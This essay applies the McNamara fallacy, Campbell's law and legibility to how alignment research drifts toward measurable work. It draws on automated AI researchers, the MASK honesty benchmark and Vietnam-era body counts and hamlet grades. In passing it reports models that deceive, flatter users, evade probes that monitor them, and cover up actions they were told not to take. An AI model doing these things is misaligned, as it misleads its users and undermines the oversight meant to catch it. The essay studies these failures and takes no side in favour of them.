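# The McNamara Fallacy, Campbell's Law and Legibility as Models of Drift in AI Alignment Research

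## Steering research whose success cannot be observed directly

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Companies that build these systems must decide how many people and how much computing power to give each line of this research. The McNamara fallacy, Campbell's law and legibility, three ideas from management and social science, describe how organisations facing such decisions come to pursue what they can count. They are relevant here because some lines of alignment research produce quantitative results much sooner than others, and some never produce any.

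Some alignment research produces measurable results within hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in small language models. Each attempt trains a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result on several tests. A whole run lasts at most 48 hours, so a manager can see scores rise within two days. Other projects study whether a safety technique that works on present models will keep working on much more capable ones. After a year, such a project may have produced only an argument, which colleagues may or may not find convincing.

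Specialists struggle to agree even on which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and could then revise their ratings. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in an estimated 53% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed in 68% of comparisons, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. These were proposals for experiments, which ought to be easier to judge. The manager is therefore weighing a score that anyone can check against a judgement on which experts disagree.

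### Why researchers work with proxies

Alignment research is ultimately about how a capable model behaves once people rely on it, in situations where misbehaviour would do real damage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to cause serious harm and then watch what it does. Research on making AI more capable doesn't have this problem, because developers can train a model, test it on the skill they want, adjust the training and repeat.

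The outcome is partly visible, because models already in use do misbehave and their developers learn from it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions they had been told not to take. But this evidence arrives only after the misbehavior, and it concerns present systems. Present models are often easy to catch because they write out their intentions while reasoning or deceive in obvious ways, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but a more capable successor might do neither.

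Researchers therefore work with proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Some proxies are tests of behaviour, such as honesty evaluations. Others are experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it, or probes that look for signs of the fault in a model's internal activity. Demand for these instruments is strong, but so is dissatisfaction with them. In July, the safety research organisation FAR.AI gathered nearly 200 people from labs, universities and governments. Its account of the day, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists shortcomings presented there, including probes that a model learns to evade and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders.

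Even with a good proxy, someone must judge how much can be inferred from the result about the system that matters. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are harmless. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to specify how. The troublesome ones are hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors on these tasks could add up, unnoticed, to a false assurance of safety. In a footnote they include "steering a body of research", which is the manager's own job, among the hard-to-supervise tasks.

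### What one honesty benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for honesty in language models, and Chen and colleagues give it as their example of a public test that makes deception measurable.

Each item in MASK tests a factual proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers first give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task, such as writing a press statement, that a false claim would serve better than the truth. They then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is a plain yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies which version of the proposition each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement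 made under pressure with the belief. If the two differ, the model has lied. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which the model lied.

The test compares S with B rather than with the truth because a model that sincerely holds a mistaken belief and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier tests that developers had taken for honesty tests mostly measured accuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A lab that tracked honesty with one of the earlier tests could therefore have seen its scores improve as its models grew, while the models became no less likely to lie.

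MASK also has gaps, which it acknowledges openly. It covers outright falsehoods but not deception by omission. It excludes matters of opinion and widely disputed claims because the testers need a fact they can verify. The intent to mislead is built into the scenarios, and nobody checks for it in the answers. Evasion is counted separately from lying, so a model that dodged every question under pressure would get a perfect score of 100%. These choices are sensible for getting a clean measurement. But people who depend on an AI system also want it not to mislead them by silence, and a manager who sees only the score can't tell that MASK doesn't test for this.

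### Automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of the company's model Claude. Each copy had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for code, and a remote server that scored every idea it submitted. The staff gave each copy a vague and slightly different starting point and let it decide how to proceed. The later agents of Chen and colleagues work in groups of five on one fault at a time. Each agent reads a literature survey and a table of the methods tried so far, writes up its next idea, submits its code to a monitor for approval, trains the model, sends it off for scoring, posts the result and starts again. This process is hill-climbing, which means changing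 a method repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the score.

Labs want such agents because they expect AI to speed up the building of more capable AI. Carlsmith's core argument for automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is that there may not be time for safety work if it has to wait for human researchers, who are slow and scarce. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at every large AI company it made estimates for, and less than 2% at some. Agents can also cost less than human researchers. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to the human researchers whose ideas they used for comparison, and the agents outscored the humans in both experiments.

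AI agents help more with some kinds of alignment work than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments given some notion of what to aim for, from conceptual research, which asks what to aim for and which metrics to use, and from the direct work of making a particular system better aligned. Empirical research best fits the abilities AI agents now have. Conceptual research is harder to hand over because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. Anthropic similarly expects that the bottleneck may move from having ideas to evaluating them. This makes the manager's original problem worse, because scored results become plentiful while the judgement needed to tell whether the scores are the right ones stays about as scarce as before.

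### Indicators, targets and research drift

An indicator is a number used to show how something is going, such as the MASK score a lab records for each new model. It becomes a target once people are rewarded for moving it, for example when next quarter's computing power depends on it. For an automated researcher, the score is a target from the start, because raising it is the whole assignment. A dashboard displays indicators that managers use to steer work, and a leaderboard is a dashboard that ranks methods or teams by score.

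Research drift is a gradual shift of effort towards questions whose progress people can measure, without a decision that those questions matter more. It can happen through small steps taken in good faith. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab splits its computing power equally between two research directions, only one of which has a score. Every quarter the dashboard shows movement in the scored direction and nothing in the other, so the manager reasonably moves a tenth of the unscored direction's remaining computing power to the scored one. After two years the unscored direction's share has fallen from 50% to about 22%, although the lab never met to discuss whether it had become less important.

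Many shifts towards measurable work are not drift, because researchers chose them deliberately and gave reasons. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with "a single, objective measure of success" for its experiment with the nine agents. It acknowledges that most alignment problems are not nearly so neat, but says that better methods on this one might later help train agents for the vaguer ones. Carlsmith argues for the same order of work on a larger scale, first automating the research that experiments can check, then using it to test and improve ways of evaluating the rest. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a forum post by frmsaul (2026), proposes giving agents the tasks with a checkable numerical result so that people have time to build threat models and design new metrics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their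 group at Google DeepMind had turned from the ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems on which it could measure progress through "empirical feedback on proxy tasks". Lindsey reports a comparable change at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter at once or within 6 to 18 months, but the stated reasons there are urgency and the growing difficulty of monitoring models by reading their output, not ease of measurement.

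A budget that has drifted and one that somebody chose can look the same from outside. A record distinguishes the choice by giving the lab's reasons, the work it has set aside, and what would make it resume that work. A choice can also become drift. If a lab plans to do tractable work first but never gives the less tractable work people or computing power, the plan has lapsed, whatever the original memo said.

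Some insiders think the whole field went this way long ago. *The Field of AI Alignment* accuses most AI safety researchers of "streetlighting", or working on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to human survival. The term comes from the story of a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The essay mostly takes this charge as given and concedes that many people will disagree. Counting publications would not show whether it is right, because the published record is skewed in the same direction. Arb Research admits that its survey of the field mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", despite efforts to include early and hard-to-describe projects. In such a survey, work that continued without producing papers would look as if it had stopped.

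### Three different faults

The three ideas describe different ways that steering by numbers can go wrong. Decision-makers commit the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, when they treat what they cannot easily measure as unimportant or nonexistent. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts what it monitors. Legibility, in the political scientist James C. Scott's sense, is how easily an outsider with power over some work can read, compare and direct it, and the fault lies in remaking the work to make it legible.

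A lab could have any one of these problems without the others. Its scores might be sound while it neglects every research direction that has no score. It might weigh all its directions carefully but rely on inflated scores. It might also split a long, open-ended inquiry into short projects that each end in a benchmark result, even though nobody cheated or thought the inquiry unimportant. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second test that the agents never see can expose an inflated score, but it doesn't help a direction that has no score at all.

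The famous stories behind these three ideas are more useful as tests than as decoration, because people eventually found out what had happened. The Vietnam War ended, pupils who had trained for one exam sat another, and foresters saw how the second planting grew. Alignment researchers cannot yet wait for an outcome in that way. The records of these cases could also contradict each idea. If gains on a rewarded exam show up in full on an exam that carried no reward, then Campbell's law failed in those schools. If commanders in Vietnam gave due weight to what they could not count, the McNamara fallacy is a poor account of that war.

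## The McNamara fallacy and its four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who ran a marketing research firm, named the McNamara fallacy in 1971. He described it in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October, and a month later in "Interpreting the New Life Styles", an article in the magazine *Sales Management*. The historian David Hackett Fischer had criticised a "quantitative fallacy" in a 1970 book, but Yankelovich linked the error to McNamara and broke it into steps.

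Yankelovich's example came from the car business. McNamara had been president of Ford before he went to the Pentagon in 1961, and Yankelovich had done research for the company in those years. *The McNamara Fallacy*, an essay by Jono in the Sketchplanations newsletter, quotes from the article and describes a study of small cars that covered both the meanings people gave to the cars and quantitative demographic data. Yankelovich thought the meanings mattered more, but Ford discarded them and kept the demographics. A reader's comment on the newsletter points out that, according to the article, the name came from this work with Ford and not from the war. Vietnam became the standard illustration in later retellings.

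Yankelovich had nothing against numbers, or against McNamara, whom he called "a brilliant and dedicated man". He was a pollster, and he turned attitudes into percentages for a living. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, cite a figure he gave to the same sales club: public confidence that business could balance profit with service had fallen from an average of 56% in the years up to 1969 to 29% in 1970. He objected to what happens when people apply a good method "too literally". Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* transcribes the four steps from the magazine:

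1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "ok as far as it goes".
2. Disregard what you can't measure, or "give it an arbitrary quantitative value". This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what you can't easily measure "really isn't very important". "This is blindness."
4. Say that what you can't easily measure "doesn't exist". "This is suicide."

Later versions changed the wording. Secret Agency Blog (2017) prints a common one, which it credits to a 1972 study called "Corporate Priorities" and places in the aftermath of the Vietnam War, although American troops were still in Vietnam that year. This version drops "very", so that what is hard to measure "isn't important" at all, which makes the third step harder to distinguish from the fourth. It also adds "easily" to the magazine's wording, so that people disregard what they can't *easily* measure. That change may go back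 to Yankelovich himself, since the text of his October speech also has "easily". The word widens the warning to cover things that people could measure if they were willing to pay for it. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the management writer Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat* with making the phrase popular.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Measuring what is easy to measure implies nothing about what is left unmeasured. A lab that records how often its model lies under pressure has learned something about lying, but it has not yet concluded anything about whether the model deceives by staying silent.

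Disregarding what can't easily be measured means making the choice without it. This can be sensible if the factor is roughly the same for every option, or if finding out about it would cost more than a wrong choice. But a manager needs a rough idea of the factor's size to know whether either is true. Inventing a number, which Yankelovich included in the same step, is worse in one respect, because an arbitrary 5 out of 10 looks exactly like a measured 5 in a spreadsheet. A rough estimate is different because it comes with a range and a reason that other people can dispute.

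The mistake about evidence begins when someone concludes that something doesn't matter much because it can't easily be measured. The difficulty is a fact about the available instruments, not about how much the thing matters. Any effect that customers' feelings about small cars had on Ford's sales didn't depend on whether Ford could measure those feelings.

Failing to find a problem can be good evidence that it is small or absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find it. If *p* is the probability that a problem exists, *d* is the chance that a test would detect it, and the test never raises false alarms, then a clean result lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its model conceals its intentions. A clean result from a test with a 90% detection rate lowers that to about 9%, while a 10% detection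 rate lowers it only to about 47%. If nobody runs a test, it stays at 50%, so presuming that the unmeasured is unimportant mistakes the absence of a test for a clean result.

Denying that the thing exists rests on the same inference but is harder to undo. If people consider a factor minor, a new finding could still persuade them that it matters. Once they decide it doesn't exist, nobody looks for evidence about it, and its absence from later reports seems to confirm that they were right. Yankelovich thought people could reach this denial quickly. He wrote of "a short, fatal step" from admitting that a computer can't hold the intangibles to deciding to forget about them.

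### Leaving a factor out gives it a weight of zero

Imagine a lab with enough computing power for one of two projects. One trains models to lie less, and the other studies how to monitor models for hidden misbehaviour. The manager scores the measurable benefit of each in points (the figures are made up) and gives honesty training 10 and monitoring 6. Both projects also have a value that nobody has measured, which is how well their results will hold up on much more capable models. Call this durability. The total value of a project is then

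*V* = *m* + *w* × *u*

where *m* is the measured benefit, *u* is durability and *w* is the weight that durability deserves. Choosing on the measured benefit alone gives the same answer as setting *w* to zero, even if everyone in the room would say that durability matters a great deal. It also gives the same answer as assuming that the two projects are equally durable.

If durability counts fully (*w* = 1), monitoring is the better project when its durability exceeds that of honesty training by more than 4 points. The manager asks colleagues for estimates, and they give very wide ranges.

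| Project | Measured benefit | Estimated durability | Total without durability | Total at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | 10 | 0 to 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 0 to 20 | 6 | 16 |

Counting durability changes the choice. A range of 0 to 20 allows for the possibility that the monitoring results have no lasting value, but it is still informative enough to act on. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two durabilities are independent, monitoring has a 70% chance of being the better project, so a manager who ignores durability and picks the other one would be wrong 70% of the time. Knowing both durabilities exactly before choosing would add about 0.9 points on average, so a pilot study that used up more than that would not be worth running.

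An estimate does not always favour the unmeasured side. If colleagues had put the durability of monitoring at 0 to 8, monitoring would have totalled 10 against 12 for honesty training, and the manager would still have chosen honesty training. Leaving durability out would then have done no harm, but the manager could only have known that by making the estimate.

### When people take the measure for the goal

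Accounting researchers call it surrogation when people act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. Their experiments are the best evidence that people go from leaving something out to forgetting that it was ever there. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied performance measures as imperfect proxies for a firm's strategy. In two experiments, they compared managers paid on one measure of a strategic goal with managers paid on several. As they had predicted, surrogation was most common with the single measure. They explain this by attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing.

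Someone whose pay depends on one number has an obvious reason to pursue it whatever they believe, as Campbell's law would predict. An effect of pay is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that managers had confused the measure with the goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, offers better evidence. It found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves showed less surrogation. Choosing a strategy does not by itself change what anyone earns from a measure, so the result suggests that how people think about the measure plays a part. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. That is discouraging for a lab that hopes to keep its staff alert through meetings about what its benchmarks stand for.

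*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports a later experiment on product innovation decisions. Flexibility in the measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another. Alignment research seems to meet both conditions, though it is very different from product innovation.

*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* also offers some evidence about the mechanism. It recorded brain activity while people read phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the strategies. A measure may displace a goal partly because it is easier to picture, but a brain scan can't show that this is why managers make the decisions they do.

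A much larger set of experiments found a milder effect, in which people still see the unquantified factor but give it less weight. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, with 9,303 participants in the eight in the main text and 13,936 in the other thirteen. Participants faced trade-offs, such as choosing between an employee with better prospects of promotion and one more likely to stay with the firm. The researchers randomly varied which quality they gave as a number and which they gave in words or graphics. People shifted towards the option that was better on the quality given as a number. The trade magazine Quality Digest summarised the finding as numbers crowding out star ratings, bar charts and verbal descriptions. The importance of the qualities can't explain this, because the same quality gained or lost influence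 depending on how the researchers presented it.

In the example of the two projects, if the dashboard shows a score for honesty training and a paragraph on the durability of monitoring, the manager will therefore probably lean towards the score, even after reading the paragraph carefully. The same can happen to patients. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* describes someone with terminal cancer who must weigh life expectancy, which is given as a number, against quality of life, which usually isn't. The researchers advise anyone presenting such a choice to stress the size of what they can't quantify.

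Neither group of experiments shows anyone denying that the unmeasured factor exists. Chang and colleagues' participants gave it less weight than they otherwise would have. Managers who surrogate behave as though nothing exists beyond the measure. People who sincerely believed that would behave the same way, but some of these managers might have answered correctly if asked what the measure was for.

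### The case for deciding by numbers

McNamara's analysts had a serious argument for their methods, based on the flaws of the system they replaced. The Pentagon had traditionally settled such problems by intuition, log-rolling between the armed services and congressional politics, according to American Heritage's introduction to an interview with Alain Enthoven, one of the young advisers known as the Whiz Kids. Under that system, when a factor wasn't measured, a service that wanted a weapon could always appeal to professional experience that outsiders lacked and therefore couldn't challenge. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith complained that decisions made purely on "military judgment" undermined civilian control, according to War on the Rocks' *In Defense of Defense Analysis*. The same article credits McNamara's budgeting system with restraining the services' demand for weapons of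 doubtful usefulness.

These analysts also saw their method, systems analysis, as an aid to decision-makers rather than a machine for producing answers. Acquisition Talk's *Can we do away with judgment/intuition in systems design?* (2020) reproduces an official defence that calls it "quantitative common sense" and says it aims to help the decision-maker by estimating what each alternative would cost and achieve. Enthoven distinguished it from operations research, which takes the objective as given and calculates the best way to reach it. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) explains that systems analysts were supposed to question the objectives too, and to explore what followed from different assumptions. Analysts who worked this way would have noticed the missing durability in the example.

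Enthoven and Smith went further and blamed some of McNamara's failures on too little analysis. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of their book *How Much Is Enough?*, reports that they attributed the F-111 aircraft's troubles to McNamara letting the Air Force and the Navy load it with more requirements than one aircraft could meet. They took a similar view of Vietnam. The explanation may be right about the F-111, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because a believer in analysis can blame any failure on too little of it.

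Psychology offers better support. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients and offenders with predictions from simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. A meta-analysis of 136 such studies by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were substantially more accurate in at most 16% of the studies. Confidence is a poor guide to who is right, because people remain sure of predictions that fit a coherent story even when they know the evidence is weak, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed. There is no obvious reason alignment researchers would be different. When Baig and colleagues asked specialists to compare research proposals, the specialists agreed barely more often than chance until they had talked to each other.

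These results are a reason not to let experts combine the evidence in their heads, but what experts notice can still be used. Many of the winning formulas took human ratings as inputs and added them up more consistently than the humans did. The statisticians could also check each formula against what happened later, such as whether a parolee reoffended. A lab that ranks projects by their value for systems nobody has built yet can't run that check, so it has less reason to trust its formula than Meehl had to trust his.

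The defence therefore supports putting a rough number on durability, but it doesn't seem to support putting a zero there. Zero is also a guess, and it always favours whichever project is easier to measure. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who holds that everything can be measured, argues that the first measurements of a thing are the most valuable because they remove the most uncertainty. On that view, the next hour of effort should go into measuring the neglected factor.

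Special pleading remains a problem, since the people who want the monitoring project could have invented the range of 0 to 20. It helps to take estimates from colleagues with no stake in either project and to ask them to write down their reasons. If the lobbying is bad enough, a manager might still reasonably count only what has been measured and accept the resulting bias. The manager would be doing so because the available estimates are untrustworthy, and would still have no reason to believe that durability is small.

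## Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam counted many things besides enemy dead, and their total for enemy dead may have been roughly right. In 1967, analysts in McNamara's own department explained why killing more of the enemy was unlikely to win the war. These records complicate the usual story, in which commanders counted enemy dead and ignored whatever they couldn't count.

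### Why the command counted bodies

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could judge their progress by the ground they held. South Vietnam had no front line, and holding a piece of ground for a week meant little. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) cites Operation Attleboro in autumn 1966, when American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a division of the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents. The rest of the division withdrew towards Cambodia and returned once the Americans had left.

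General William Westmoreland, who led the US command in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, planned to destroy the enemy's large units first and then pacify the villages, or bring them under the South Vietnamese government's control. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave him several numerical goals for the year, such as increasing the population living in secure areas by 10% and the usable roads and railways by 20%. Of these goals, he ranked highest the one to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field.

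The crossover point was the command's term for the point at which enemy losses would exceed replacements and the enemy's forces would begin to shrink. Soldiers counted bodies to estimate these losses. As Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* (2024), the command then assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 (35 by 1967) had died of their wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled.

The body count therefore came from the strategy at least as much as from a love of numbers. McNamara later said the crossover point was the reason for the count, and Moïse doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without McNamara. McNamara also did not think that the right numbers guaranteed success. In December 1965, two months before the Honolulu conference, he agreed with President Johnson that there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did.

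### How accurate were the totals?

Many of the generals distrusted the counts. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. As Jones recounts in *Post-War Truth Telling*, an article for the US Army War College, 64% completed the questionnaire. Of those who did, 61% called body counts "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with American dead, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

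This survey shows what senior officers believed, or were willing to say anonymously, about a war that had gone badly. Some may have found it easier to blame the statistics than their own decisions. More than a third of the generals didn't answer, so the share of the whole group who thought the counts were often inflated could be anywhere from 39%, if all the non-respondents would have disagreed, to 75%, if all of them would have agreed. "Often inflated" also leaves open how large the errors were. The respondents could also be badly wrong. A year before the South Vietnamese army collapsed, 57% of them gave it a better than even chance of holding out.

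In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, Askonas (2017) defends the headquarters figures. Drawing mainly on Daddis's research, he points out that the command collected more than 180 measures and that Westmoreland knew the limits of body counts. Based on what historians now know about North Vietnamese losses, he thinks the totals were off by no more than 15 or 20%. In his view, the worst distortion happened in field units, whose officers were competing for promotion.

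The army's use of many measures is a weak defence. Daddis rejects the idea that it had only one indicator, but he also finds that the body count came to dominate in 1966 because no other measure could show whether the command had reached the crossover point. He criticises the staff for collecting too much data and analysing too little of it. The number of indicators also doesn't show which of them could advance a colonel's career.

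The estimate of 15 to 20% is also open to doubt. McNamara's Systems Analysis office, where Enthoven worked, estimated enemy dead at 29% below the command's figure for 1966 and 34% below it for 1967. If the analysts were right, the command overstated the dead by about 41% in 1966 and 52% in 1967. The analysts couldn't tell how much of the difference came from double counting, false reports or civilians counted as enemy dead.

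Moïse suggests how a badly inflated count could still have produced a realistic total. He accepts that officers exaggerated wildly, but thinks that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where anyone could count them. Artillery and bombs killed people in places nobody inspected, disease killed others, and soldiers carried away their dead. These uncounted deaths may have equalled or even outnumbered the ones officers invented. The American claim of 851,000 communist soldiers killed between 1965 and 1972 is not obviously inconsistent with Vietnam's later figures of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. But Vietnam's figures are probably too rough to confirm an error as small as 20%.

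Even if the two errors cancelled over the whole war, they might not have cancelled in a given month or for a given battalion. A modest error could also change the conclusion when losses were near the crossover point. Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy can replace 7,000 soldiers a month and the command counts 6,000 dead. Adding 35% gives losses of 8,100, which is past the crossover point. But if the count is 20% too high, only 5,000 died, losses are 6,750, and the enemy force is still growing.

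### Officers judged by the count

Under the command's rules, soldiers could count only men of fighting age and other people known to have carried arms, and they were not supposed to report probable kills. Daddis writes that in practice they rarely marked corpses to prevent double counting, and that the army might accept canteens in place of bodies torn apart by shelling. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, remembered callers on the radio telling him to make up a number when he had none.

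Officers had good reason to comply. Enthoven and Smith wrote that "padded claims kept everyone happy," whereas a low claim could prompt questions about why so many Americans had died for so little. One division ran a contest that gave each platoon 10 points for every "possible body count" and deducted 500 for every American killed, so a platoon could offset one American death by claiming 50 enemy dead. When McNamara visited a division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's.

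The count also changed what units did. Officers usually held a field command for six to twelve months, which was too short to show much progress in winning over a village, and they had few figures for that work. Pursuing the enemy produced a body count within days. Colonel Donald Siebert, a brigade commander, re-examined his tactics when his count was low, even though his superior did not press him about bodies. He concluded that his battalions were protecting the area as they were supposed to and that the enemy was avoiding them.

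Moïse describes the same effect in a case that did not require false reports. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents.

Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, is the starkest field case. According to Askonas, the 9th Infantry Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but found only 748 weapons, almost 15 dead for every weapon. Some of the gap may exist because survivors carried weapons away or because some insurgents had none. But troops killing many unarmed civilians, inventing bodies, or both would also produce such a gap, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

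Officials responsible for pacification were furious, because the operation had undone years of their work. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, still gave Ewell a higher command. Abrams thought population security was a better measure than the body count, but he never revised the command's system of measures. Donald Campbell later used body counts as an example of his law, and the behavior of the field units fits it well.

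### How headquarters shrank the enemy

Askonas may be right that field units did the most to distort the body counts, but headquarters distorted the other figure it needed, the size of the enemy's forces.

Moïse reports that by May 1967 the command's intelligence chief had new estimates that would have roughly doubled the figure for the enemy's political organisation and raised those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change. That summer even the lowest defensible figures gave a total of well over 400,000, while the published total was 297,000. The next intelligence chief told his staff that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one the press already had. In October the command left the militias and the political organisation out of the total, which fell to 235,852.

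The pressure also affected the estimates of regular troops. When the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, the command listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July it admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501. Moïse thinks that if headquarters had acknowledged the build-up, people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

The staff had estimates, although uncertain ones, and their superiors rejected them because accepting them would have made the war look worse, not because the quantity was hard to measure.

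### What the Pentagon's analysts concluded about attrition

According to Time's review of their book, Enthoven and Smith reported that their office had shown the enemy could fight on for years even if the inflated counts were true. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints studies that explain why. The first, from May 1967, examined detailed accounts of 56 firefights in 1966. In 37 of them, the enemy ambushed American troops, attacked them as they landed or assaulted their positions. In seven more, the Americans ran into concealed defenders who surprised them.

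The analysts also read reports on 77 American operations. They could classify only about a third of the enemy losses, and 62% of those came from fights the enemy had sought. They concluded that attrition depended largely on the enemy's willingness to fight. If the enemy found its losses too high, it could start fewer battles, and more American patrols would not necessarily raise its losses again.

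In September 1968 the office tested this with monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. Enemy deaths correlated strongly with enemy attacks (0.91), moderately with the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations, and hardly at all with the number of large allied operations. The analysts estimated that the enemy could sustain the loss rates of early 1968 for at least three more years.

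The Army Staff objected that a side does not dominate the battlefield if it uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat. It also called the comparison uneven, because an allied operation counted once no matter how many fights it included, while each enemy attack counted separately. The analysts replied that in a long guerrilla war, controlling one's losses matters more than winning decisive battles.

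The Army had a fair point about the comparison, and the analysts had called their conclusions tentative. The correlation can't prove that the attacks caused the deaths, since both would have risen whenever the enemy decided to stand and fight. But that explanation still leaves the decision with the enemy, as the analysts claimed. The finding also doesn't depend on an accurate body count, because exaggerating every month's count by the same proportion would leave the correlation unchanged.

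McNamara had reached a similar view by late 1966, when he argued that the command was increasingly unlikely to break the enemy's morale, even if its attrition figures were accurate. Reaching the crossover point was still the main military goal until 1968.

### Turning a hamlet into a letter

Body counts did not show who controlled the countryside. In 1967 the Americans began to measure this with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which covered more than 11,000 hamlets. At first, American district advisers used their own judgement to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control.

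These grades were biased upward. American and Vietnamese officers could improve their career prospects by making their districts look safer, and the South Vietnamese government might leave a hamlet off its lists if the government had no officials there. Moïse still considers the grades more realistic than the body counts or the estimates of enemy strength. His figures show that the grades could reflect setbacks. The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 45% a year later, fell back to 40% by May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, and reached 81% in January 1970. Fewer than 4% had an A by then, because the government was spreading its control thinly over as many hamlets as possible.

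Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' judgements did not always match conditions on the ground, so the Americans hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how it worked:

1. Advisers answered 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly.
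2. A computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups. For each group it began by treating all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities with each answer.
3. It converted these probabilities into an average score between 1 and 5 and rounded it to a whole number.
4. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained.

The rounding could turn a tiny difference into a whole grade. Suppose there were only two groups, and a hamlet scored 4.7 in one and 4.49 in the other. The computer would round these to 5 and 4, average them to 4.5 and round down to 4, a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 would get two 5s and an A. Military planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet.

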